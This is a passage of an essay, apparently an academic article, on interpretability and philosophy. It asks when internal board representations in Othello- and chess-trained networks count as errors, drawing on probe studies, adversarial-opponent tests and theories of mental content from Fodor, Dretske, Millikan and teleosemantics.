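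Computing the board from local rules isn't an error by either standard. If the rules together give the right board for every history, it doesn't matter that no single part of the network applies the update function *U*. But training favors rules that help on the training games. A rule that fails only in configurations that are rare in those games hardly hurts performance on them, so it can survive as a coinciding cue. Random play often produces odd configurations, which might explain why the random-game network still makes legal moves after detours. In championship games, the same configurations may be too rare for training to correct the rule. This is a guess, since the study examined only a network trained on random games.

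### Chess networks and hostile opponents

Chess provides a comparison at equal size. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks of one design on six sets of chess games, using four training objectives. The table shows five networks trained in the usual way, to predict what comes next in a game record. In the test, the network plays Black from 1,000 openings in its own training games, while White makes random legal moves. The network fails if its top prediction is an illegal move or a false signal that the game is over.

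| Training games | Legal moves on unseen games | Test games failed | Failed by illegal move | Failed by false ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 95.4% | 60.9% | 25.1% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.4% | 82.3% | 72.4% | 3.5% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% |
| 8 million by the Stockfish chess program | 99.8% | 14.9% | 12.1% | 1.1% |
| 16 million by people on the site Lichess | 99.9% | 10.7% | 4.9% | 2.4% |

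The two kinds of failure don't add up to the total, and for the network trained on 10 million random games they account for less than half of it. Comparisons between the columns therefore need some caution.

With 500,000 training games, the kind of game made almost no difference to the ordinary rate of legal moves. Against random opponents, the network trained on random games failed more often overall, but the one trained on high-quality games made illegal moves more often. A test game stops at the first failure, so a network that wrongly ends many games has fewer chances to make an illegal move. We therefore can't tell from either the overall failure rate or the illegal-move rate which network follows the rules better.

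The size of the training set had a clearer effect. With 20 times as many random games, failures through illegal moves dropped from 60.9% to 9.3%. This makes it more likely that, as gjm argued on LessWrong, the small training set explains much of the championship Othello network's 5.17% error rate.

Shorter games also help explain the low failure rates of the Stockfish and Lichess networks. A network that has learned good moves can beat a random opponent quickly. The Lichess network's test games lasted 50 moves on average after the opening, compared with 107 for the network trained on 10 million random games, so it had about half as many chances to fail.

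Adversarial opponents are also a harder test than random ones. In the strongest attack, White chooses the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. This attack succeeded in 97.2% of games against the network trained on 10 million random games and in about 39% against the Lichess network. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess network did better because it predicts good moves, which keep the game close to its training data. When they repeated the attack on the Lichess network from random openings, it succeeded in 66.7% of games after ten random moves by each player and in 86.4% after 30. Positions after longer openings are also later in the game, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole increase.

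Another of their training objectives replaces the move played with equal probabilities for every legal move in that position. Training then covers the legal moves that players leave out, but not the positions they leave out. On unseen games, the Lichess network trained this way predicted legal moves 99.98% of the time. Against random opponents it failed in 91.4% of games, although only 15.1% of games failed through an illegal move. Its test games also lasted much longer, averaging 132 moves after the opening.

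Balogh and Jelasity also excluded games of more than 150 moves from all the training sets, and many networks became extremely unreliable once a test game passed that length. The rules of chess don't change at that point, so these are errors by the rule standard. By the statistical standard, the predictions are neither right nor wrong if the cut-off counts as part of the process that produced the games. The researchers take the sudden failure as a sign that the networks don't use a board representation that is independent of game length. But the failure could instead come from the input format, whatever the network had learned about chess. Networks of this design learn a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and training never adjusts the vectors for places that no game reaches.

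The study also provides evidence on the LessWrong suggestion that a network, like a blindfold player, may choose a move that is legal only on its internal board. In one attack, White picks the move that maximises the error of a linear probe trained to read the board from the network. Of the illegal replies, 14% were legal on the probed board for the network trained on 10 million random games, and 19% for the Lichess network. The shares were 39% for the network trained on 500,000 random games and 31% for the one trained on 500,000 high-quality games. (These figures follow the table's caption. The paper's text describes the ratio the other way round, which doesn't fit its conclusion.) So with plenty of training data, most of the illegal moves were illegal even on the probed board.

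Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed boards have little causal connection with the predicted moves. But their probes read the last layer, and Hazineh and colleagues found that in Othello, editing the board in the last two layers does not affect the moves. The network may compute its move from a board in an earlier layer that differs from the one in the last layer. The probes also misread roughly 8% to 12% of occupied squares in the Lichess network and the network trained on 10 million random games, so some of the mismatch between boards and moves may come from probe errors.

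Language models can propose illegal moves even when they don't have to work out the position from a list of moves. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave general language models a complete position in standard notation and asked for the strongest move. They used 500 positions that are common in master games, 500 that arose from ten random moves by each player, and 500 with pieces on random squares. For all the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the rate of illegal moves rose sharply as the positions became less familiar. The models' training text almost certainly includes the rules of chess, so having the rules in the data isn't enough to ensure legal moves in unusual positions.

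### Illegal moves after training on random games

When the training games consist of random legal moves, an illegal move has zero probability under *P*, so any probability the network gives it is an error by both standards. Cao and colleagues measured how these errors add up in Othello-GPT. The network's probabilities implied an average chance of 7.1% that a game would include an illegal move by move 58. In the games they sampled, 11.5% did. The calculation leaves out positions in which a player forfeits, which may explain some of the gap.

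These figures are consistent with the network's top prediction being illegal only once in 10,000 moves. Spread evenly over 58 moves, 7.1% comes to about 0.13% per move, and moves with such small probabilities are rarely the top prediction. The measure is a running total, so its growth with the move number doesn't show that the network gets worse late in the game.

Cao and colleagues also examined the activations that an illegal move produces. They replaced one move in legal games with an illegal one and trained linear probes to recognise the change. One probe separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Another classified each move as legal, played onto an occupied square, enclosing nothing, or legal only for the opponent. Its accuracy was 78%, where guessing would give 25%. Moves onto occupied squares were the hardest to identify, although the rule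 against them is the simplest.

Illegal moves could be partly detected without labelled examples, because the activations tended to change less than usual from one move to the next after an illegal move. A score based on this change ranked a randomly chosen illegal move above a randomly chosen legal one 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure rose to about 75% with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of many separate features. At the threshold the researchers chose, 37% of legal moves in a comparison set were still flagged as illegal.

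In these games, the illegal moves are exactly the moves with zero probability, so the probes that Cao and colleagues describe as detecting rule violations may instead be responding to how unexpected a move is. Championship games would separate the two explanations, because they include positions in which one legal move is so bad that strong players never choose it. If the activations after that move looked like those after an illegal move, the probes would be tracking frequency, but if they looked like those after an ordinary legal move, the network would be representing something closer to the rules.

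### One vocabulary, several sets of rules

Chawla and colleagues changed the rules themselves. Their variants of Othello share a vocabulary of 66 tokens (the 64 squares, a skip and a filler), so the same list of moves can belong to more than one game and lead to different boards. They trained eight-layer networks on either 20 million games from a single set of rules or 40 million from a mixture.

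Each altered rule in the training data is false by the standard of official Othello. Under Chawla and colleagues' definition of a world model, however, a network trained on a variant should be probed for the variant's board. Probes trained on the same activations with labels from official Othello would presumably score worse on squares where the two games differ, but both scores would be accurate measurements of the same network.

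When the training set is mixed, as in the earlier example of a correct and a faulty program, the best prediction depends on how likely each game is. Applying the rule standard there requires first deciding which game's rules count.

Few of these studies check the same internal board against both the official rules and the training games. Li, Vafa, Balogh and Cao, with their colleagues, mainly check boards or moves against the official rules. Random legal games don't produce a conflict between the two standards. Human games may produce one, but nobody knows the probabilities of the players' moves well enough to say when a network's predictions are right. Games generated by a program with altered rules avoid both problems, because researchers can calculate the official board, the program's board and the exact probability of each move.

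The faulty program described earlier, which ignores one diagonal direction, would serve the purpose. Researchers could train one probe on labels from the program's board and another on labels from the official board, then compare the two on squares where the labels differ. For example, after C4 and C3, D4 is "mine" on the program's board and "yours" on the official one. They could then edit the activations so that D4 changes from "mine" to "yours". If the network predicts from the program's board, the edit should shift probability from B2 and F6 to D3 and raise the network's loss on the program's games.

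## Misrepresentation and why correlation cannot set the standard

Suppose someone ran this experiment and the edit to D4 shifted the predicted moves as expected. The network would then have a state that follows the faulty program's board and guides the network's moves, but we couldn't say whether the state is mistaken without knowing what gives it its content. The state is true if its content is that D4 is Black's on the program's board, but false if its content is that D4 is Black's under the official rules.

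### States that correlate with too much

Smoke is a sign of fire because fires reliably produce it. On the simplest informational theory of content, an internal state likewise represents whatever it reliably correlates with. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that smoke means fire, in this sense, only if there is a fire, whereas the sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning when Colleen is healthy. A representation must also keep its meaning when it is wrong. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) distinguishes representations from reflexes and mere causal effects by their capacity for error.

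A common example is someone who looks out of a window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. A brain state that normally responds to horses has responded to a cow. We would like to say that the state means "horse" and is wrong this time, but Fodor (1984) argues in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* that correlation can't justify this. Both horses and cows at night trigger the state, so it correlates better with "horse or cow at night" than with "horse". If the best correlation fixes the content, the state means "horse or cow at night" and is correct about the cow. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Correlations can be strong or weak, but as Fodor puts it, there is "no sense to the notion of a miscorrelation".

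The same argument applies to a single square. Suppose a network has a state that nearly always indicates that E4 is "mine", but the network misses one kind of flip. When White plays H1 and flips all six discs on the diagonal to A8, E4 turns white, but the state still reads "mine" on Black's turn. Out of 1,000 positions with this reading, E4 might belong to the player to move in 990, while in the other ten the opponent has just flipped it from H1. "Mine, or just flipped from H1" then fits every case, including the ten that "mine" does not fit. On the informational view, the state therefore has the broader content, so it is right even in the ten cases where it leads the network to predict illegal moves.

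A trained network's activations depend only on the move list, so in principle one could list every history that produces a given reading, and the reading would correlate perfectly with being on that list. This is true of any network, however badly it predicts. If a reading represents whatever it correlates with perfectly, then it can't be wrong, whether the standard is the game's rules or the statistics of the training games. In *Covariance II*, Cummins makes the general point that any reason a causal theorist has to think a state misrepresents something is a better reason to think someone has misdescribed its content.

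One response is to require a weaker correlation. In *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, Sober, Shapiro and Roche observe that misrepresentation is obviously possible if content needs only a positive correlation. "Mine" easily passes this weaker test, but so does "mine, or just flipped from H1". For a network trained on the faulty program's games, the program's board and the official board would probably both pass, since they agree on many squares. The weaker condition therefore allows for errors but doesn't determine which readings are errors. To address the disjunction problem, Sober and colleagues appeal to natural selection and identify circumstances in which it favours a belief with the simple content over one with the disjunctive content.

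### Limiting the correlation to training

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that only correlations during a learning period fix a state's content. During that period, a teacher makes sure that only the right things trigger the state. If something else triggers it later, the state is false. A child who learned to recognise horses in daylight would then be wrong if she took a cow for a horse at night.

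Two of Fodor's objections to this proposal are weak when applied to networks. He argued that learning has no definite end, but a network's training stops at a known step. He also argued that the proposal doesn't cover innate representations, but a network has little or no internal board before training.

Fodor's main objection concerns what would have happened during training. If a cow at night triggers the state the day after training ends, it would presumably have triggered it the day before. If such possibilities count, training correlated the state with "horse or cow at night" all along. Fodor argues that Dretske has to count them because of what Dretske said about another case. Someone on a planet with both water and a chemically different liquid that triggers the same responses might learn the concept of water from samples of only one of them. Dretske held that this person's concept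 covers both liquids.

The odd-or-even cue, which a network can learn from Othello games without forfeits, is a similar case. If White has to forfeit in a new game, a white disc on E4 is "yours" for Black's next move, but the network represents it as "mine". Because this representation occurred during training only when E4 was "mine", Dretske's proposal seems to count it as false, as the rule standard does.

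But the reading also occurred only when E4 belonged to the player whose turn it would be if turns strictly alternated. Both descriptions fit every training game, so the correlation in those games gives no reason to prefer "mine". If we also count games that could have been in the training set, the second description fits better because it still holds after a forfeit, and under that description the network made no mistake.

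Dretske could reply that the teacher would have corrected the response to a cow. Fodor rejects this because content would no longer depend on correlation, and because the theory would rely on the teacher's intentions, which are themselves representations. The second reason is weaker for networks, because the training loss changes the weights without anyone intending anything about individual squares. If the games had included many forfeits, the odd-or-even cue would have produced bad predictions and training would probably have removed it. But Fodor's first reason still applies. Content would now depend on what training would correct, and we would have to decide which missing games to imagine. Adding games from the faulty program, for example, would push the network towards that program's board.

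Fodor later proposed a different solution, asymmetric dependence, which ranks the causes of a state by which depend on which. Cows at night trigger the "horse" state only because horses do, but horses would still trigger it if the person learned to recognise cows in the dark, so the state means "horse". This works well for the missed flip, since further training on long diagonals could presumably remove the false "mine" readings and keep the true ones. With the odd-or-even cue, however, the network responds to a disc being "mine" only because it responds to the cue, so the state represents the cue and is correct after a forfeit.

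Both results depend on how we imagine the links breaking. Cummins objects that the theory needs them to break in a different way for each half of the comparison. If missed flips stopped triggering "mine" because the network no longer responded to ownership of E4, discs that really were "mine" would stop triggering it too, and the asymmetry would disappear.

### Where a probe gets its standard

Training a probe means searching for a correlation with labels, and in Othello those labels usually come from a game engine that follows the official rules. The 0.4% of squares that Nanda and colleagues' best probe misread are therefore errors by the rule standard, but that figure doesn't show whether they are also errors by a standard of the network's own.

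Apparent errors in a network's representation might not be the network's own. A commenter on Wentworth and Petersen's *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about interpreting neural networks, distinguishes misrepresentation from mismeasurement. If a feature labelled "cat" also responds to raccoons, the model may be confusing the animals, or the tool that found the feature may have distorted it. The commenter adds that later parts of a model may correct a faulty detector's mistakes, so the model as a whole needn't share them. This appears to happen in Othello-GPT, where some neurons apply crude local rules that other parts of the network have to correct.

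Researchers can't discover the network's own standard by training probes on several sets of labels and choosing the set with the lowest error, because that is the best-correlation principle again. For a network trained on the faulty program's games, labels from the program's board would probably give a lower error than labels from the official board. In the example with the missed flip, a probe that reads the state perfectly has a 1% error rate on "mine" readings when scored against the official board. Relabelling E4 as "mine" after every missed flip would reduce that rate to zero. If researchers kept adjusting the labels in this way, the network could never be wrong by the resulting standard.

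*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies Fodor's argument to methods that measure how similarly different AI models arrange their internal states. These methods can show that two models organise information alike, but not what any state represents or which of its occurrences are errors. Probes go further because their labels name a candidate for what a state represents, but the researcher still has to justify that choice.

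### Locating errors in predictions

The disjunction problem is also the main subject of Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue. They argue that interpretability methods mostly look for an activation vector that is active if and only if, say, horses are involved. A vector that represents horses would fail this test whenever the network mistook something else for a horse. Researchers might then wrongly conclude that the vector stands for several unrelated things. Petersen adds that when a language model outputs the claim that the earth is flat, people can call it false by their own standard, but "by its own lights" the model may be predicting the next token well. The remedy they discuss is to ask what training optimised the vector to do.

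A commenter replied that functions aren't needed. On this view, only the predictions people base on a concept can be right or wrong, not the concept itself. A "horse" response to a cow at night is mistaken if and only if it causes bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would show. An observer who confidently expects a horse will be wrong. But if the observer expects brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, the state may just mean "horse or cow at night".

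This deals well with the missed flip. If the reading meant "mine, or just flipped from H1", a good predictor would use it to spread probability over the moves that are legal in either case. The network in the example instead predicts as though E4 were definitely Black's, so some of its predictions fail. How the network uses the state gives evidence about its content that the correlation didn't. The commenter's test is close to the statistical standard, and it also counts the reading of D4 as correct for a network trained on the faulty program's games.

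The idle distinction is harder for this view. In the row with square 6 filled, the colour of X makes no difference to any later move. Suppose the network reads X as black when the moves made it white. Its predictions are the same as if it had read X as white, so the reading isn't mistaken by the commenter's test, and it may not even be about colour. A person at the board could check the disc by looking at it, as they could check the cow with a flashlight, but this network only receives and predicts moves.

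Someone who holds the predictive view could accept this result. The same commenter argues that once we know all the traits a category would help us predict, there is nothing left to get right or wrong about the category.

However, the network may use the same activations for X when square 6 is empty, and misreading X's colour then leads to a bad prediction. If the reading means "black" because of its effect on those predictions, it would be odd for it to lose that meaning when a disc fills square 6. The commenter's test doesn't settle whether to judge the reading by the predictions that this type of state supports across many positions or only by its effects in this one. By the first standard, the reading is false even when X's colour doesn't affect the prediction. By the second, it has no content here that could be false.

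### Tracing a wrong move to a wrong square

A bad prediction can also come from later layers that misuse a correct board representation, so we need a way to test whether the representation caused the error. Millière and Buckner describe such a test, using grammar as their example. Suppose a language model predicts a plural verb for a singular subject. The researcher checks whether a probe for grammatical number classifies the subject as plural. If it does, the researcher shifts the activations towards "singular" and leaves other information intact. If the model now predicts a singular verb, this is evidence, though not proof, that a false internal state caused the original error.

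For the missed flip, a researcher would look for an illegal move that would be legal if Black still owned E4, and check that the probe reads E4 as "mine". Changing E4 to "yours" in the network's internal board should then make the illegal move less likely. Earlier experiments used parts of this procedure. Balogh and Jelasity checked whether illegal chess moves were legal on the probed board, but such a match doesn't show that the board caused the move. Li, Nanda and their colleagues showed that editing the internal board changes predictions, but their edits made it differ from the actual position, whereas the full procedure would start from an error and repair it.

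Millière and Buckner add that the procedure works only once a theory has supplied a correctness standard and a candidate content. This corresponds to what Harding calls the "misrepresentation condition" for representation. Following the philosopher David Chalmers, they treat this condition as a check on theories of content, not as something that determines content by itself.

The network trained on the faulty program's games shows why the proviso matters. Suppose that, after C4 and C3, changing the network's reading of D4 from "mine" to "yours" moves probability from B2 and F6, which the official rules forbid, to D3, which they allow. A researcher who goes by the official rules would conclude that the edit corrected the reading of D4, while one who goes by the training games would conclude that it made a correct reading wrong. The second researcher could also apply the procedure in reverse,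 treating the prediction of D3 as the error and changing D4 back to "mine".

This conflict hardly arises in the grammar example, because most training text follows the rules of agreement. Millière and Buckner think the standard must come from what a state has the function of representing, and that function can depend on how training selected the state.

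## Teleosemantics and the function that training gives an internal board

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Pumping is its function and the sound is a side effect, so a heart that can't pump is failing even if it still thumps. Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which a state's content depends on functions of this kind. A state whose function is to match something can fail to match it, so these theories allow for the errors that correlation couldn't explain.

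### Functions from selection

Most of these theories derive functions from history. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that Z is the function of X if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a counterexample that Wright conceded. A man grips a pole, and an electric current running through him stops him from letting go. His grip is there because it conducts the current, but conducting current isn't its function.

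Later accounts therefore refer specifically to selection. In 1991, Karen Neander defined an organ's function as what organs of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the animal's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the underlying genes. Even a heart that has never worked has the function of pumping, because it belongs to a type that natural selection favoured for pumping.

The selection can be recent, and it can be a process other than biological evolution. Some philosophers count only recent selection, so on their view penguins' flippers, which descend from forelimbs once used for flight, no longer have that function. Others allow that learning can supply functions. Justin Garson argued in 2011 that a process can select structures by retaining some and losing others, even if none of them copies itself. Applying teleosemantics to networks requires a broad notion of selection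 like this one, because training adjusts a single set of weights and produces no offspring.

In a move-trained network, the selecting process would be gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Philosophers in this tradition also distinguish the producer of a representation, which generates it, from the consumer, which uses it. For the network's reading of E4, the producer is the earlier layers that compute the reading from the moves, and the consumer is the later layers that use it to predict the next move.

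### What the earlier layers respond to

After his learning-period proposal, Fred Dretske developed a theory that starts from the producer. In this theory, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it gets that function when learning recruits it to guide behaviour because of what it indicates. The reading "mine" on E4 would then mean that E4 belongs to the player to move, if training gave the reading its influence on the predicted moves because it indicated E4's owner.

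For Dretske, a state indicates something only if the probability of that thing, given the state and certain background conditions, is 1. Fodor questioned whether states often meet this requirement while a creature is learning. A network's states don't, because it starts with random weights and nothing in it tracks E4 reliably until training is well under way. The theory fits networks only in a weaker form, which requires the reading to have matched E4's owner often enough to be useful.

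Another difficulty is that a state can indicate one thing by means of another. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down to the oxygen-free sediment where they can live. A bar magnet held above them can draw them upwards to their deaths. Dretske was looking for a simple natural case of misrepresentation, but he saw that whether this is one depends on how we describe the magnets' function. They misrepresent if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but they are correct if it is to indicate the local magnetic field.

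Othello-GPT's earlier layers receive moves, not disc positions, so they compute E4's owner from patterns in the move list, much as the bacteria find sediment through magnetism. If the reading represents one of those patterns, it isn't wrong when a crude rule assigns E4 to the wrong player, because the rule has still detected its pattern. To solve this, Dretske required that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing, so that no fixed set of nearer signs could be what it represents. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the set of signs is fixed after all. A network stops learning when its weights are frozen, so the same objection applies throughout its use.

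Neander accepted the nearer kind of content. On her view, as described in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026), toads have states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and natural selection kept these states because they helped toads catch flies. She takes the states to represent such objects, so a toad that snaps at a moving pellet has represented it correctly. For a network, the equivalent content would be whatever feature of the game the earlier layers came to respond to.

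### What the later layers need

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau each proposed in 1984 that the consumer matters instead. Papineau illustrates the idea in *Teleosemantics* with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call and look down when they hear the snake call. For Papineau, a call is true when the hearers' response would help them survive. Running into a tree is a good response to a leopard, so the leopard call represents a leopard, even if the caller gave it after seeing something else.

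The later layers play the same role as the monkeys that hear the call. In a game from the faulty program, which doesn't flip discs along one diagonal direction, the reading "D4 is mine" after C4 and C3 leads these layers to favour B2 and F6 over D3. This preference lowers the loss if D4 is Black's on the program's board, so on a consumer-based view the reading correctly represents D4 as Black's.

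Across different positions, uses of the reading "mine" on D4 succeed when D4 belongs to the player to move. Someone might describe this condition more narrowly. In this position the reading favours B2 and F6, and using it lowers the loss whenever one of them is the next move, so perhaps it is only a forecast of those moves. But with other discs around D4, the same reading favours different moves. The narrower description would need a separate forecast for every arrangement of the other squares, and together those forecasts would amount to the condition that D4 belongs to the player to move.

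A consumer-based view also gives no content to readings that no part of the network uses, such as those from the single-layer network that Hazineh and colleagues couldn't steer by editing its board. Those readings resemble the thumping of the heart, which is a by-product and not its function, so their disagreements with the rule board shouldn't count as the network's errors. The same may be true of the last-layer boards that Balogh and Jelasity read from their chess networks.

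### The task of the whole network

Nicholas Shea's theory adds a level above producers and consumers, the task functions of the whole system. A task function is an outcome that the system produces robustly, meaning across a range of inputs and circumstances, and that evolution, learning or a similar process has stabilised. Internal states get their content from the relations to the world that explain how the system achieves this outcome. Such a relation may be a correlation or an exploited correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among external things and the system's success depends on the match.

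According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), prediction training stabilises a language model's disposition to produce statistically probable continuations, because the probability of words given the words before them drives each change to the weights. With moves in place of words, the task function of Othello-GPT is to match the frequencies of moves, and legality isn't the task in its own right. A network trained on random legal games has to predict legal moves because illegal ones never occur, and a network trained on championship games also has to predict the players' preferences.

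The statistical standard therefore seems right for the network's output. It doesn't follow that the same standard applies to the internal board.

### The argument from the training objective

The case for judging the board by the statistical standard has five steps:

1. The function of a state determines when it is correct.
2. The function of a state is the effect for which training kept it.
3. Training rewarded only fit to the moves in the training games.
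4. So the function of each square's state is to fit those moves.
5. So an internal board that fits those moves is not wrong.

Several philosophers reason similarly about language models. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) concludes that the activations of models trained only to predict text represent "co-occurrence statistics", or which words tend to appear together. *Are language models rational?* (2024) allows that such a model may have internal representations, but argues that truth might not be part of what makes them correct.

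For Othello-GPT, the third step is true because the loss has no term for the board, but the fourth doesn't follow from it. Natural selection kept hearts, kidneys and lungs because animals with good ones were more likely to survive and reproduce. If this shared benefit were each organ's function, a doctor couldn't distinguish heart failure from kidney failure. The heart's function is its particular contribution to survival, which is to pump blood. Neander's definition likewise identifies an organ's function with what it did to contribute to fitness.

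By the same reasoning, training kept the useful parts of the network because they lowered the loss, but each part's function is its own contribution to lowering the loss. The state for E4 contributed by giving the later layers information about who owned E4. In step 2, "the effect for which training kept it" should refer to this contribution, whereas step 4 refers to the benefit that all the parts share, which is the lower loss.

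The conclusion in step 5 can then be false. During open-heart surgery, a machine keeps the patient alive while the heart is stopped and isn't performing its function. Similarly, a network's predictions might fit the games while its board is wrong. If an internal board had the errors that Vafa and colleagues found, with wrong colours but the right set of legal moves, the next prediction could be perfect even though the states for the miscoloured squares didn't match the discs' owners.

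Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to argue that, because training minimised a language model's prediction error, the model only predicts tokens. They find two mistakes in this argument. The first, overlooking later training for other purposes, doesn't apply to Othello-GPT. The second is treating the training objective as a full description of what the trained system does, and step 4 makes a similar mistake about the system's parts. Avoiding the fallacy isn't enough to establish any part's function, though. We also need evidence of what the part contributes, and the experiments that edit single squares provide some.

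The corrected argument doesn't always support the official rules. In the faulty program's games, "mine" on D4 helped because it matched the board the program was using. A reading that matched the official board would have led to worse predictions, and training would probably have changed it. So the network is right about D4 in these games, as it was under the statistical standard, but here it is right because of the state of the program's board.

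Suppose someone now gives this network the first two moves of a tournament game, C4 and C3. It reads D4 as "mine" and puts two fifths of its probability on the illegal moves B2 and F6. If the reading helped in training by matching the actual game board, then it is false in the tournament, where D4 is white, even though the same moves and activations gave a true reading in the program's game. A defender of the network could reply that the reading represents D4's owner under the faulty rules, which fits every training game equally well and makes the reading true in the tournament too.

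### The frog's fly and the odd-or-even cue

The defender's reply is an instance of a general problem, which philosophers usually illustrate with the example of a frog. A state in the frog's brain makes it snap at small, dark, moving things, and in the ponds where its ancestors lived these were mostly flies. We can say that natural selection kept the state because it responded to flies, or because it responded to small, dark, moving things. If the frog snaps at a pellet, the state is false on the first description of its function and true on the second.

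The odd-or-even cue creates the same problem when no training game includes a forfeit. "Mine" on E4 helped in those games because it matched E4's owner, and also because it matched the player who would own E4 if turns strictly alternated. A defender of the statistical standard could accept the correction to step 4 and still argue that the evidence supports the second description, under which the network makes no error after a forfeit.

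However, we can sometimes determine a function even when two effects always occur together. Hearts have always thumped as they pumped, but only the pumping carried oxygen around the body. We can apply the same causal reasoning to E4. Black can enclose white discs between a new disc and E4 because the disc on E4 is black. The move number affects which moves are available only through whose turn it is and who owns the discs. So the owner of the disc on E4 explains why the predicted moves were the ones played, and the move number explains this only indirectly.

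On a consumer-based theory, what a state represents depends on what benefits the system that uses it. The frog's stomach benefits from food and gains nothing from smallness or darkness, so the frog's state represents food. The later layers benefit from information about the owner, so "mine" represents ownership and becomes false after a forfeit. On a producer-based theory like Neander's, "mine" instead represents whether a number is odd or even, because the earlier layers respond to that difference as the toad's visual system responds to small, dark things.

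The consumer-based answer seems better for an internal board. Most researchers accept that the network has a board because the readings affect its predicted moves, so it makes sense to look for the readings' content in what those effects require. A sceptic can correctly point out that gradient descent would have made the same changes to the weights under either description. But we can't separate the heart's pumping from its thumping by counting surviving offspring either, and we still say that its function is to pump.

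### What philosophers conclude about trained models

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training meets the teleosemantic requirement because a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in minimising the loss. They also hold that language models playing games like Othello "represent the game environment", for instance by representing board states. Their main example is Othello-GPT, whose training games followed the official rules. Their conclusion is therefore compatible with either the official rules or the training games determining what counts as correct for a network trained on games from a faulty program.

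Philosophers who doubt that prediction gives a model representations of the world are mostly concerned with language. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) reports that Patrick Butlin doubted in 2021 that language models' outputs could be meaningful, because predicting words is a task that stays within language. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that at least some models escape the problem, particularly those trained further on people's ratings of their answers. Millière and Buckner explain that this later training can favour internal states because they contribute to accurate answers, which gives those states a function concerning the world. The 2025 paper on structural correspondences similarly argues that people who rate answers reject some of them because of what they mean, whereas prediction training penalises a word only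 for being improbable.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that the raters are connected to the world, while the model's history is connected to it only through them. He adds that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animal behaviour such as feeding and fleeing, which doesn't depend on language. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* similarly concludes that later training directs a model's representations towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and ratings, rather than towards the world itself.

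Much of this disagreement doesn't carry over to Othello. Language poses a difficulty because cats and cities lie outside the text, and a model can predict text about them without ever encountering them. Millière and Buckner accept that predicting the next word strongly favours internal states that track grammar, because grammar affects which words can follow. In Othello, the board similarly determines which moves can follow. Goldstein and Levinstein compare the game's rules to a language in which some moves are grammatical and others aren't. So a philosopher could deny that prediction alone gives a language model representations of cats and still hold that it gives Othello-GPT representations of who owns E4.

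Applied to Othello, the claim about co-occurrence statistics could be that an internal board represents which moves tend to follow which. In most positions, this would be hard to distinguish from the claim that the network represents discs, because two different boards usually lead to different moves sooner or later. The two claims differ for discs that can no longer affect any move, since a network that misread such a disc would still represent the move statistics correctly.

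Later training can also change a reading's function in Othello. Suppose a network learns to predict moves and is then trained on Majority Tiles, the task of identifying which colour has more discs. If this later training keeps a reading because it contributes to the count, the reading's function is to match that disc's colour, whatever its function was before.

### Does gradient descent select anything?

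Natural selection works on random mutations, while gradient descent calculates which direction will lower the loss. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) nevertheless counts gradient descent as cumulative selection, treating the network as what changes and its weights as the features under selection. It argues that counting such biased search as selection does little harm. Such cases still satisfy the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for selection, which concern variation, inheritance and differences in success. Goldstein and Levinstein also find the lack of randomness irrelevant, because in both processes optimisation creates a clear difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of a goal.

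The difference in timing may matter more than the difference in randomness. A mutation spreads after animals that carry it have done well, whereas gradient descent estimates the effect of a small change and makes the change before it has helped with anything. So past success doesn't explain why a new weight is there. But training keeps adjusting the network, and it tends to change a weight whenever that would lower the loss. If a reading of E4 survives millions of further games, this is partly because losing it would have made the predictions worse. Garson's notion of selection by retention covers that history.

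Training also retains some things that make no difference, because a weight that doesn't affect the loss gets no gradient from it. A reading's survival therefore doesn't show that it has a function. Better evidence would come from removing or editing the reading and measuring the loss on the training games, since that is the loss training reduced. Most editing experiments instead compare the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on an edited board, which shows how the network uses the reading but only indirectly why training kept it.

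### Unfamiliar positions

Millikan ties functions to what she calls Normal conditions, which are the conditions that held when things of a given type performed their function in the past and that explain how they performed it. They don't have to be common. Few sperm reach an ovum, but the presence of an ovum is still a Normal condition for fertilising one.

An internal board may fail in positions that the training games didn't contain. For example, the championship network's board might fail after random detours. One might object that the readings have no function in such positions and so can't be wrong there.

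Millikan's account separates being wrong from being defective. A sperm that never meets an ovum keeps its function and may have nothing wrong with it. Similarly, a network's reading of E4 can keep its content in a position unlike any in training. If the network reads E4 as "mine" when it belongs to the opponent, the reading is false, although no part of the network is broken. Teleosemantics still applies when a position has zero probability under the process that produced the games, whereas the statistical standard can't determine whether a reading of such a position is correct.

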